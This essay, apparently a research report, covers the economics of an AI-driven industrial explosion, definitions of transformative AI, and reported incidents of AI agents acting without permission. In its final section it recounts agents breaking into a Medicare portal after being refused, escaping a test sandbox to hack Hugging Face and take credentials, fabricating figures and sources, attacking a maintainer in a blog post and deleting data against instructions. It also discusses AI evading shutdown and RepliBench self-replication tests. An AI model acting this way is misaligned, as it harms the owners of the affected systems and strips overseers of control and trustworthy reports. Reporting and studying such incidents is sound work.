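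This schedule describes an economy that is automated from the first day, with a planner who always invests in the right industry. Real investors would order too many of some machines and too few of others, and they might hesitate before investing. Existing plants would also need human crews for their night shifts until robots arrived. But firms will probably have built many robots and data centres before AI can do everything, which would shorten the schedule.

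Such a boom could not start without people. Binder thinks more people might work in factories while it lasted, as investors bid for construction workers and machinery. During those years, workers could still stop the build-out by refusing to take part, if enough of them understood what they were building and agreed to refuse.

### Energy, metals and chips

A machine economy cannot grow faster than its power supply. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used to make it, and argued that no solar-powered factory could copy itself faster than that. The argument is sound, but the limit is slightly too strict because panels can start powering the production of new panels from their first day. The shortest doubling time is therefore 0.69 times the energy payback time, or about eight months for the best panels and nearly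 three years for the worst.

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* also finds that energy is the tightest limit. With today's solar technology, the electricity sector takes 1.6 years to return what goes into it, and the whole economy can grow by at most 48 percent a year. Fossil fuels would allow faster growth, but quadrupling the economy would use up most of the world's oil, and burning enough coal would wreck the climate. The need to store solar power tightens the limit further. An earlier estimate in the series allowed only four hours of batteries for each solar plant, and Binder agreed with a reader that this is not enough.

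Better technology could loosen the limit. Today's panels last some 25 years, and much of their material protects them from the weather. Binder designed a thin panel that lasts one year and found that a system of these panels, with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, could generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Counting the factories that make it and the delays in building them, the system could double in a little over two weeks. The design uses solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale, and the doubling time accounts only for energy limits. Binder thinks robots and chips, with their long supply chains, might hold growth back more.

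Metals seem less of a problem. Copper is the hardest case, because an economy ten times today's size would have to mine ore with about 0.15 percent copper, compared with 0.5 percent now, and would need roughly three times as much mining equipment per ton of copper. Below 0.1 percent, the copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock, and the energy needed to extract them could rise 100-fold or more. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, and it makes up about 8 percent of the earth's crust.

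Another reader pointed out that opening a mine takes over a decade from exploration to a feasibility study, and then more than four years of planning, permits and construction. Davidson replied that a three-year building time doesn't force the whole economy to wait three years for each doubling. If robots double every year, firms can build eight times as many mines in each three-year round as in the one before. That is correct, but firms would have to order those mines years before demand for the metal existed, and building more mines at once doesn't shorten the search for deposits. Davidson also asked how much of the delay is due to paperwork, which his estimate assumes won't cause delays.

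The objection about chips has the weakest answer. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* expected the most advanced chip factories to be the main bottleneck, because their suppliers are so specialised and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so firms could spend much more on them without slowing everything else. He added that he hadn't studied this in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector. An input-output table is poor at detecting such bottlenecks, because it can show that an economy spends little on advanced chips compared with steel, but not that only a handful of firms know how to make the machines that print the chips.

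### Smaller machines

In the third stage, machines would multiply faster by becoming smaller. Small organisms usually reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double in number within days under ideal conditions, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar use these doubling times as a rough guide to how fast advanced machines could multiply. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast in which Davidson talks to his colleague Will MacAskill, calls this stage atomically precise manufacturing.

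The cost of making a product tends to fall as production grows, which suggests that robots might multiply faster as their numbers increase. Davidson and Hadshar guess that the number of robots will have to double between one and five times for the doubling time to halve. If it takes three doublings, the figure for the economy as a whole, and the first takes a year, the doubling time would fall below a week after 18 doublings, in less than six years. There would then be about 260,000 times as many robots. The trend cannot continue forever. If Davidson and Hadshar's most aggressive version continued until robots used 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the earth, the doubling time would end up under a second.

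Copying itself is also much easier for a fruit fly than for a factory. A reader explained that animals and many microbes grow quickly because they eat molecules that other organisms have already made, while a factory has to extract its metals from rock. Davidson answered with duckweed, which feeds on sunlight, water and air and still doubles within days. But duckweed is little more than a floating leaf, and the fourth part of Binder's series adds that algae can double in hours but cannot generate electricity or hold a stable shape at large sizes, so nothing like them could power an economy.

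A more modest route would use smaller versions of ordinary machine tools. An engineer commenting on the third part estimated that most industrial processes run five times faster at a fifth of the size, and that a miniature machine shop could copy itself in about five weeks. It would make tiny products at first, and later the tools to make full-sized ones. Ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule, and the estimate is one person's rough calculation. Binder's main result doesn't depend on very small machines, so doubts about them do little to weaken it.

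### Who would want it, and who could stop it

Another reader of Binder's series asked who would buy all these goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. One answer was that the machines' owners might want more machines for an arms race or some project of their own, regardless of consumer demand. Binder adds that rival countries gain an advantage by saving. If two equal countries can each grow by 80 percent a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have more than twice the production of the second after two years.

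This explains why a few governments or companies might reinvest heavily, but not why a whole society would. Davidson conceded that people consume about 80 percent of output today, and that if they kept doing so, doublings would take five times as long as he and Hadshar estimated. A doubling estimated at one year would take five, which is still average growth of nearly 15 percent a year.

Regulation is largely absent from these numbers. Binder's third part assumes that AI eliminates all the time now spent on permits and administration. Binder expects rivalry to undermine any ban, and that rivalry is a good reason to doubt that a ban would last forever. But mines, power stations and factories are much harder to hide than software. Other countries would see the build-out while it still depended on imported machinery and chips, and could refuse to supply them.

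Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. Someone who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder partly agrees, accepting that full automation may not happen. Binder's series treats the usual forecasts of slow growth as predictions that it will not.

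In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep growing very rapidly, but they consider economic growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5 percent is more reasonable. If machines could do all the work by 2030, energy output in Binder's model would double by about 2035, growing about 17 percent a year on average. GDP could grow more slowly than physical production, but probably not by enough to reconcile the two forecasts. Both forecasts could be right if full automation came only in 2040.

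## What counts as changing the world

People who disagree about whether AI will change the world often have very different amounts of change in mind, and some don't mean economic growth at all. An economy growing by 17 percent a year would look transformed to almost anyone, but growth of 4 or 5 percent could pass for an unusually good decade.

### The main definitions

The usual term is transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky set out its best-known definition for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that leads to a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

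- AI systems can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems can perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or earned over half of the world's wages.
- An AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

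"Unaided" describes what the systems could do without people's help, whether or not people help them. Karnofsky points out that scientists might keep working alongside such systems because the two could work faster together. AI could therefore be transformative in his sense even if people took part in every discovery.

Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* explains that the organisation means a far bigger change than most people do when they talk about transformative technologies or a fourth industrial revolution.

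*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) includes smaller changes by defining three levels. At every level, the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Narrowly transformative AI could bring about such a change in one domain, as nuclear weapons did in war. Transformative AI could affect most important parts of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI could also cause radical changes in measures of human progress and well-being, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's "transformative" is roughly equivalent to the paper's "radically transformative".

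Irreversibility is easy to achieve on its own. The QWERTY keyboard, one of their examples of a technology that people can no longer easily abandon, dates from 1878, but few people would say it changed the world much. In their scheme, how much a technology changes the world depends mostly on the breadth and size of its effects. They find no clear evidence that any single technology has reached the top level, since the great revolutions seem to have come from clusters of technologies. They think AI might reach that level because it is arguably a cluster itself.

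*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets a threshold of growth in total factor productivity at least 3 to 5 times the historical average, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). When the same three economists edited a conference volume, they gave contributors a description of a technology instead. Their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* starts from the "country of geniuses in a data center" imagined by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Such a technology might exist for years before productivity grew that fast.

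Tom Davidson set a higher threshold in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), where he defined explosive growth as the world economy growing by 30 percent a year, about ten times its average rate since 1900. He also reported that Ajeya Cotra was then using "transformative AI" to mean AI that pushes growth to about 20 to 30 percent a year.

Alex Flint's *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* uses power over the future of life on the planet as its standard, without setting a numerical threshold or a date. The standard concerns the influence a system has, so a finance system counts as powerful even in a year when it changes nothing.

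### How far apart the thresholds lie

The time an economy takes to double is

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

An economy growing 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years (0.693 ÷ 0.0198). At 30 percent a year, it doubles in about 2.6 years (0.693 ÷ 0.262), and after 35 years it would be nearly 10,000 times its original size.

| Yearly growth | What it corresponds to | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
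|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | American income per person since 1870 | 35 years | 1.2 times |
| 3% | The world economy since 1900 | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 3.6% to 6% | 3 to 5 times the past growth of American productivity | 20 to 12 years | 1.4 to 1.8 times |
| 20% | The lower end of Cotra's earlier range | 3.8 years | 6 times |
| 30% | Davidson's explosive growth | 2.6 years | 14 times |

The third row uses the 1.2 percent a year that Jones and Tonetti found for total factor productivity in American private business. Output would grow faster than that, because higher productivity also attracts investment. In the textbook growth model, with labour earning 65 percent of income, output per worker would eventually grow by 5.5 to 9.2 percent a year (3.6 ÷ 0.65 to 6 ÷ 0.65). Annual growth of nearly 10 percent by 2040, as in Jones and Tonetti's faster case, would probably meet the economists' definition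 but would be only a third of Davidson's threshold.

Davidson illustrates explosive growth by saying that ten years of it would bring as much progress as the last hundred years. The figure is closer to 89 years, because a decade of such growth, compounded yearly, would multiply an economy by 14, which takes 89 years at 3 percent. Someone could reject his forecast and still expect the biggest economic change in living memory.

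### Why thresholds are hard to apply

Any threshold needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can double the threshold. Three times the "historical average" is a much higher target if the average comes from the productivity boom of 1995–2004 than if it comes from the slower 2010s. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also give a range, so productivity growth of 4 percent would meet the threshold at the lower end of the range but not at the upper end.

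A threshold based on human tasks can also shift as those tasks change. The investor Vinod Khosla has proposed a threshold at which AI can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. In a 2024 draft of their agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal observe that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of what people did in 1800, and people moved on to other tasks. Karnofsky avoids this problem by fixing his list of jobs at 2016.

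Credit is harder to settle when people carry out the act. Suppose an AI system designs a malaria vaccine and nurses give it to 100 million children. The whole benefit depended on both the design and the nurses, so it makes no sense to give the AI system 60 percent of the credit and the nurses 40. It is more useful to ask which parts people played. Here people acted, and a regulator presumably gave permission, but people might have decided nothing about the vaccine itself. Karnofsky's clause about scientists would count this system, whether or not nurses gave the injections, if it could have done all the research unaided and the vaccine had led to a big enough transition.

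Judging how much AI has changed the world also requires estimating what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. American productivity growth has risen from about 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year. If the faster growth lasted ten years, GDP per person would be 7 percent higher than otherwise, which Syverson calls substantial but hardly unprecedented. AI may not have started the acceleration. In the version of the paper published by the think tank EIG (2026), Syverson notes that it began while investment in AI was still small compared with the economy. It also began at about the time when Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses more often as the pandemic eased. AI may be contributing by now, and that will become more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts.

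The remaining difficulty is deciding when to judge. Davidson dates the electrification of Britain and America from 1880 to 1950. An assessor in 1900, when hardly any homes had electric light, would have called it a disappointment. If the economy moved ten times as fast, the same process would take seven years, so a sensible waiting time depends on the speed the assessor is trying to measure. Cotra once avoided this problem by defining transformative AI as software that would speed up world growth tenfold if people used it everywhere it was profitable. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, an essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, quotes the definition. Cotra's definition removes the effect of slow adoption, but it refers to a world that nobody can observe until adoption has finished.

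### What the statistics miss

Even a clear threshold is of little use if the figures leave out much of what AI does. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) expect economic statistics to show a transformation only after a long lag, because statisticians must first update their categories and sometimes their concepts. In May 2025, OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users. The use of the service by the other 96 percent or so doesn't appear in the national accounts as household consumption.

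GDP can also miss changes in quality. Statisticians often measure health care by its cost or revenue, so a more accurate diagnosis at the same price adds nothing to recorded output. GDP can fall while people become better off. If a chatbot correctly tells a patient that a rash is harmless, the patient is spared a doctor's visit that would have counted toward GDP.

Coyle and Poquiz give a good example of how economic statistics can miss a change in the way people work. If anyone had compiled input-output tables during the industrial revolution, the tables would have shown the textile industry using more steam engines and producing more cotton, but not the rise of the factory system. To see that, somebody would have had to count factories and urban textile workers. Coyle and Poquiz similarly want today's statisticians to record which tasks people perform, how long the tasks take and what results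 from them.

These gaps could easily hide a percentage point of growth. They could hardly hide 30 percent, but at that speed prices become a problem.

Suppose an economy makes 100 haircuts and 100 robots, each worth one dollar. Automated factories then make 10,000 robots, the price of a robot falls to one cent, and the number of haircuts stays the same. At the old prices, output has grown by a factor of

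(100 + 10,000) ÷ (100 + 100) = 50.5

At the new prices, the old output would have been worth 101 dollars and the new output is worth 200, so the factor is

(100 + 100) ÷ (100 + 1) = 1.98

The economy has a hundred times as many robots, and its output has grown twofold or fiftyfold depending on the prices used. American statisticians multiply two such figures and take the square root, which here gives tenfold growth.

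Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because an industrial explosion would disrupt the prices needed for the conversion. He also thinks physical output is a better guide to what matters, since military power, human employment and material abundance depend on how much gets built. In his fastest-growing economy, every industry expands at the same rate, so the choice of prices does not affect the result. The choice does matter during the transition from today's economy to that one, because machinery grows much faster than energy.

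Counting physical goods is the right choice for Binder's purpose, but as a general measure of change it would miss events as large as a cure for dementia, a collapse of public trust, or a coup.

### Control without growth

Kokotajlo objects to using GDP at all to judge how soon AI could become dangerous. In his view, the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster growth and loss of control would both be effects of more capable AI, but they might need different capabilities and take different lengths of time, so it would be a coincidence if they arrived together.

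An AI system capable of changing politics might not transform the economy. If it cost a million dollars a day to run, it would be too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might pay that much for an adviser that kept winning. Raising world output also means designing products, building factories and competing with established firms. An AI system that wanted to stay in place might only have to convince the authorities that its safety tests were sound and its critics were paranoid. Rival powers might also keep their best systems secret, which would keep them out of the wider economy.

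Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity. The start of the industrial revolution is usually dated to 1760, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850.

The example shows that power can shift enormously without showing up in world GDP. It is weaker evidence that the outcome was settled by 1700, since China and Japan were still independent and most of the colonies later became independent. World GDP is also a poor measure of conquest, because it adds the conquerors' gains to everyone else's losses. A count of warships or of ports under European control would have shown the change clearly. The objection therefore shows that growth can't be the only measure, but power might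 still be measured in some other way. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that control must be lost before growth takes off, and thinks it could also be lost at the same time or years later.

### Five cases

A table of cases makes the disagreements easier to see. It includes electricity, treated as if it were an AI technology, to test whether an effect of that size would count as changing the world.

The mathematical case is an AI system proving a famous conjecture. Binder notes that by August 2026 AI systems had begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems.

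The other three cases are imaginary. In one, AI does most of the work in a world economy growing by 30 percent a year, while people set the goals and can stop the work. In another, an AI agent shuts down a continent's power grids for three months, and thousands of people die before engineers restore power. In the last, AI systems gain the final say over governments and armies while the economy keeps growing at 3 percent a year.

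| Case | Karnofsky's first definition | Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's level | Productivity growth 3 to 5 times the average | 30% growth | Flint's power over the future of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Not by itself | Transformative | No | No | Yes |
| The mathematical proof | No | None | No | No | No |
| 30% growth under human direction | Yes | Radically transformative | Usually | Yes | Yes |
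| The attack on power grids | No | Narrowly transformative, if it changes war for good | No | No | Perhaps |
| Loss of control without growth | Yes | Probably radically transformative | No | No | Yes |

The third row includes the word "usually" because output can grow much faster than productivity. Binder's machine economy grows by building more machines of the same kind, with no new technology. Once capital earns nearly all the income in such an economy, growth in capital accounts for nearly all the growth in output. Total factor productivity would then barely rise, even if output doubled every year and the economy had clearly been transformed.

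The proof fails every test, although Binder lists original AI proofs among the things that would have sounded like science fiction ten years ago. It is irreversible, and a program can check it without relying on anyone's judgement. But a proof changes things outside mathematics only if somebody uses it, as is true of the data from Flint's Mars rover. The proof is better evidence of ability than of changing the world, because a system that can settle a famous problem can do some of what Karnofsky's clause about scientists requires, though developing a technology usually takes experiments as well.

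This verdict could also be too early. The mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory, and less than forty years later cryptographers were using it to make codes.

The attack on the power grids is hard for the economists to classify because their measures count only growth. Output would fall for three months and then recover, and the repairs would add to GDP. For Flint, whether the attack counts as changing the world depends on whether the system could repeat it. The disaster would be temporary if engineers could prevent another attack, but a system that could cut the power at any time would have a lasting hold over everyone who needs electricity.

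The size of a change is also quite separate from its independence from people. The attack might involve no human intermediary between the agent's decision and the blackout, yet it doesn't count as changing the world under most of the definitions. Growth of 30 percent under human direction meets nearly all of them, even though people still make the decisions and give permission. "AI could change the world without human intermediaries" therefore combines a claim about size with a claim about independence, and evidence for one often doesn't support the other.

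### Three claims that someone could check

In July 2026 a group of economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). It warns that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this could bring an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" in much less time (quoted in Forbes, 2026). The wording is reasonable for a call to prepare, but nobody will be able to tell in 2036 whether the warning was right, because the quoted passage doesn't say how to measure the transformation and "could" is compatible with any outcome.

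The 2024 draft of the economists' agenda recommends watching many indicators together, because no single indicator has a value that would mark a sharp boundary. This would help people follow a transformation as it happens, but it would not settle a disagreement about whether one had happened.

Cotra offers a better test when she describes what machines might eventually do better than people. She considers goals in the physical world, such as mining some ore or sending something into space, that one could explain to an alien, who could then judge whether they had been achieved. The alien needs no opinion about what counts as transformative. It also has no stake in the answer, which matters if the question is whether AI has taken over human institutions.

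The vague claim could be rewritten as three claims that come close to passing this test:

1. *Production.* By the end of 2040, the world will generate at least twice as much electricity in a year as it did four years earlier, and people will have done less than a tenth of the hours of work needed to build and run the added power stations. The International Energy Agency will rule, using its own statistics and inspections of a random sample of stations.
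2. *Discovery.* By the end of 2040, malaria will kill fewer than half as many people a year as in 2025, and at least half of the fall will be due to a drug or vaccine that AI systems and laboratory robots developed with no person choosing or carrying out any research step before human trials. The World Health Organization will rule.
3. *Control.* By the end of 2035, an AI system will have kept running on at least 1 percent of the world's AI chips for a full year after the owners of those chips and their governments began trying to shut it down. Engineers whom several governments have appointed in advance will rule, by inspecting the data centres in person.

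Electricity is a good measure for the first claim because countries already record it and it needs no adjustment for quality. Coyle and Poquiz also suggest it as an indicator of how much people use AI. Doubling in four years means growth of 19 percent a year, well above the economists' mark and below Davidson's. On Binder's schedule for energy, the claim would probably come true if machines could do all physical work by the early 2030s. If they could do it only in 2040, the claim would fail even though an industrial explosion was about to begin. A later deadline would be fairer to Binder, but it would mean a longer wait for the result.

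The second claim allows people to volunteer for trials, approve the product and give the injections. It excludes them only from the research, which is the part Karnofsky's clause is about. The alien could count deaths but would struggle to tell whether a change in them was due to the product. Health authorities could deal with this by choosing at random which districts received the product first and comparing deaths before the others received it. A success would save around 300,000 lives a year but would still fall far short of an industrial revolution, so anyone who wanted to apply Karnofsky's threshold would have to require a much larger effect.

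Someone who believes only that these things could happen can still estimate how likely they are. In 2016, Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within twenty years. Davidson gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause explosive growth this century. He combined a chance of over 30 percent that human-level AI arrives in time with a chance of over a third that explosive growth then follows. The two forecasts give the same minimum probability for different events, with deadlines more than sixty years apart.

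The third claim has the largest blind spot. It would detect a system that people were openly trying to stop, and inspectors would not have to trust any data the system had handled. But in Kokotajlo's quieter story, the authorities believe the safety tests and nobody ever orders a shutdown. The year would never start, so the claim would be false even though people had already lost control.

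## What AI agents have done so far without people acting for them

No AI agent has come close to making any of those three claims true. But agents have had smaller effects without human help, including some in 2026 that nobody had asked for.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an unreleased model how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI trains and tests its models on many such questions and expects them to use published statistics. This model, which ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, had trouble finding the figure. The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with aggregate figures on Australia's public health insurance, refused its requests several times, Anthony Albanese said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). The model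 then got into non-public parts of the site, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files to the server, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

The agent gained access to little of value. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records, and the government found no sign of a wider breach. Jose and Thomas quote the defence minister, Richard Marles, as saying that the portal did not hold individual claims, bank details or medical histories.

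But the official accounts have changed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows that OpenAI's first email to Services Australia, which runs the portal, mentioned one small test file and no access to credentials. OpenAI's public apology 18 days later, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Marles had also said that the company's agents behaved in an "entirely normal" way on three other government sites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later reported that on one of them, in Victoria, agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a health reporting system. The company could not tell how much of that system was meant to be open. Each correction slightly increased the reported harm, though it is still not large.

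The intrusion happened before dawn on 19 June, Australian time, and nobody noticed at the time. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and test runs. On 10 September, OpenAI reported it to Services Australia by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email a day and a half later.

In this case people chose the question, but the agent chose to break in and did so by itself. It still relied on OpenAI's staff to keep the model's servers running and on Australian public servants to keep the portal running. OpenAI had let the model search the live internet, but nobody had allowed the intrusion, and nobody was watching who could have called it off.

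The intrusion broke no existing law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and the government has accepted a proposal for a new offence of failing to prevent such behaviour. In the case of Perplexity's shopping agent, the court could attribute the access to a shopper who had asked for it, whereas the person who asked about skin medicines had not asked for the intrusion.

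### Hugging Face

A month later, a group of agents did something much more elaborate. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of the agents given those 198 tasks began looking for the answers on other people's computers, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

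The agents had no permission to use the internet or contact one another, but they found ways to do both, and left messages where other agents would see them. Over several days in July they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. Agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. They did not affect OpenAI's customers, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, according to Paubox.

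The break-ins did not raise any agent's score. Most of the agents had already found the answers by cheating, but they kept going because they had read that the test would also check how they got the answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

The agents divided up the work. One was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because it had no authority to do so. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. The agents had something like a system of approval, but it was a poor safeguard because any agent could approve anything.

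The incident is also the best evidence so far of agents recovering from a setback. On 5 July, OpenAI's security team began responding to an outage the agents had caused. The team wiped the agents' messages when it rebuilt the server, without understanding what they were. Another team at the company had seen some of this activity in late May. By 8 July the agents had a new place to leave messages.

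The agents could not have done this without OpenAI, however. The company supplied the computers and electricity that ran the models the whole time, and its staff repaired the server that the agents had crashed. For nearly ten weeks after the first message, nobody understood what was going on. When an alert exposed the activity on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the test runs.

OpenAI thinks ordinary precautions would have made a big difference. In a later test, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise other systems when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The company's current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. These figures are encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the monitoring. Nobody knows how well the monitoring would detect unfamiliar behavior.

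### Other cases

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour. It published the first six in September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes them. One model, asked for a company's earnings, searched for access keys that other people had left exposed and used them without permission. It still could not find the figures, so it made some up. Another had calculated the answer to a question about lake sizes, but the user wanted a source, so the model put a file online and cited it. These six cases caused no significant damage, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026).

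Some later incidents were more serious. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the October batch involved financial, medical and government data, and that OpenAI called two of the incidents critical, though it had taken months to discover them. OpenAI's agents also took over a wiki and used it to swap tips on cheating in their tests, according to Fortune (2026). FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* reports that autonomous agents have got into websites of American universities, the commerce department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

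Anthropic disclosed three similar cases, in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations during security tests, and Meta disclosed one involving its own model. The Indian Express reports that in all four, somebody had set up the test wrongly and connected the model to the internet. The Claude models treated their targets as part of the exercise. OpenAI has described the same kind of mistake at Irregular, a firm that tests its models. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, found their own way out.

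We can't calculate how often agents do such things from a list of published cases. OpenAI warns that the reports describe individual instances, and the company decides which to publish. The list also omits cases nobody has found. Rarity is little reassurance at this scale, because if only one run in a hundred million went seriously wrong, a billion runs would still produce about ten incidents.

### Acts that people allow

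Agents do most things with permission. People approved the dots' dinner orders and the nine pizzas, for example, before they were placed. Sending a message is easier for an agent than getting someone dinner, because software can complete the whole task. If a user has connected an email account, the agent may send a message before the user sees it.

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular charting program, described an extreme example in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). After he rejected code an agent had submitted, the agent looked into his background and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The agent's anonymous operator later said they had not told it to do this, but nobody can check that claim. If it is true, the agent decided on the attack and carried it out, and the operator only gave it an account and left it alone.

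An agent can also act without permission when its user has taken care to require it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked a personal agent to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It started deleting them anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. By her account, the agent had condensed a long history to fit its memory and lost her instruction. The pizza customer's spending limit was safer because the bank enforced it and would have done so even if the agent had forgotten the limit.

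Agents can have a more lasting effect by writing software, because a program keeps working after the agent has finished. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to the computers in Google's data centres. According to the company's announcement in May 2025, the rule had been in use for over a year and was saving an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. It assigns jobs continuously, without anyone carrying out the assignments, and far too fast for anyone to approve them. But engineers picked the problem, defined what counted as a good solution, tested the result and chose to install it. They also preferred a rule that people could read, which makes it easier to remove.

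An agent with direct access to a live system can do damage just as easily. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives, after he had told it to make no further changes. He got the data back. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones. Like the bank's limit, this separation is outside the agent.

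### Laboratories

Chemistry and biology are a harder test of direct action because something physical has to happen. In early 2026, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and asked it to lower the cost of making a protein outside living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of reaction mixtures, the laboratory's machines made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. OpenAI reported in *GPT-5 Lowers the Cost of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis* that after six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the protein had fallen by 40 percent.

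People had chosen the goal and the protein. They also prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded them, improved the procedures and watched over the equipment. All of this work was necessary, though none of it was intellectually impressive. Even if people had only done the loading, the experiment would fail the previous section's test for discovery.

Checking the results may be harder to automate than loading. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) described the A-Lab, a laboratory in Berkeley where software chose recipes for new inorganic compounds and robots mixed, heated and analysed the powders. They reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 compounds it tried. Leeman and colleagues (2024), chemists outside the project, reanalysed the measurements and concluded that the robots had produced materials but none of them were new. They attributed the mistaken claim largely to unreliable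 automatic analysis.

The main cases compare as follows:

| Case | Deciding | Acting | Maintaining | Permitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | OpenAI's staff set the question, and the agent chose to break in | The agent | Staff of OpenAI and Services Australia | OpenAI allowed the search, and nobody allowed the break-in |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's staff set the test, and the agents chose their targets | The agents | Staff of OpenAI and Hugging Face | Nobody at either company |
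| Blog post about Shambaugh | The agent, by its operator's account | The agent | The operator and several internet companies | The operator, in advance and in general terms |
| Google's scheduling rule | Engineers chose the problem, and the agent found the rule | Software | Google's engineers | Google's engineers |
| Protein experiments | People set the goal, and GPT-5 designed the mixtures | Machines, with people loading them | Laboratory staff | OpenAI and Ginkgo |

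AI agents have sometimes decided and acted in place of people. In the unintended cases they did so without permission, but in every case people still did the maintenance.

### Whether agents could support themselves online

An agent would depend less on any one company if it could rent its own computers, copy itself onto them and earn enough to pay for them. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute divided this into 20 kinds of task for *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) and tested five models on them. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. Models could rent computers from cloud providers, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would stay running. The researchers concluded that no model yet posed a credible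 threat of replicating itself in this way.

Models' success rates on such tests then rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, although the institute still thought a real attempt was unlikely to work. Completing a chain of tasks is also harder than completing any one of them. An agent with a 60 percent chance at each of five consecutive stages would complete all five about 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵), though it could try again if nobody had noticed it.

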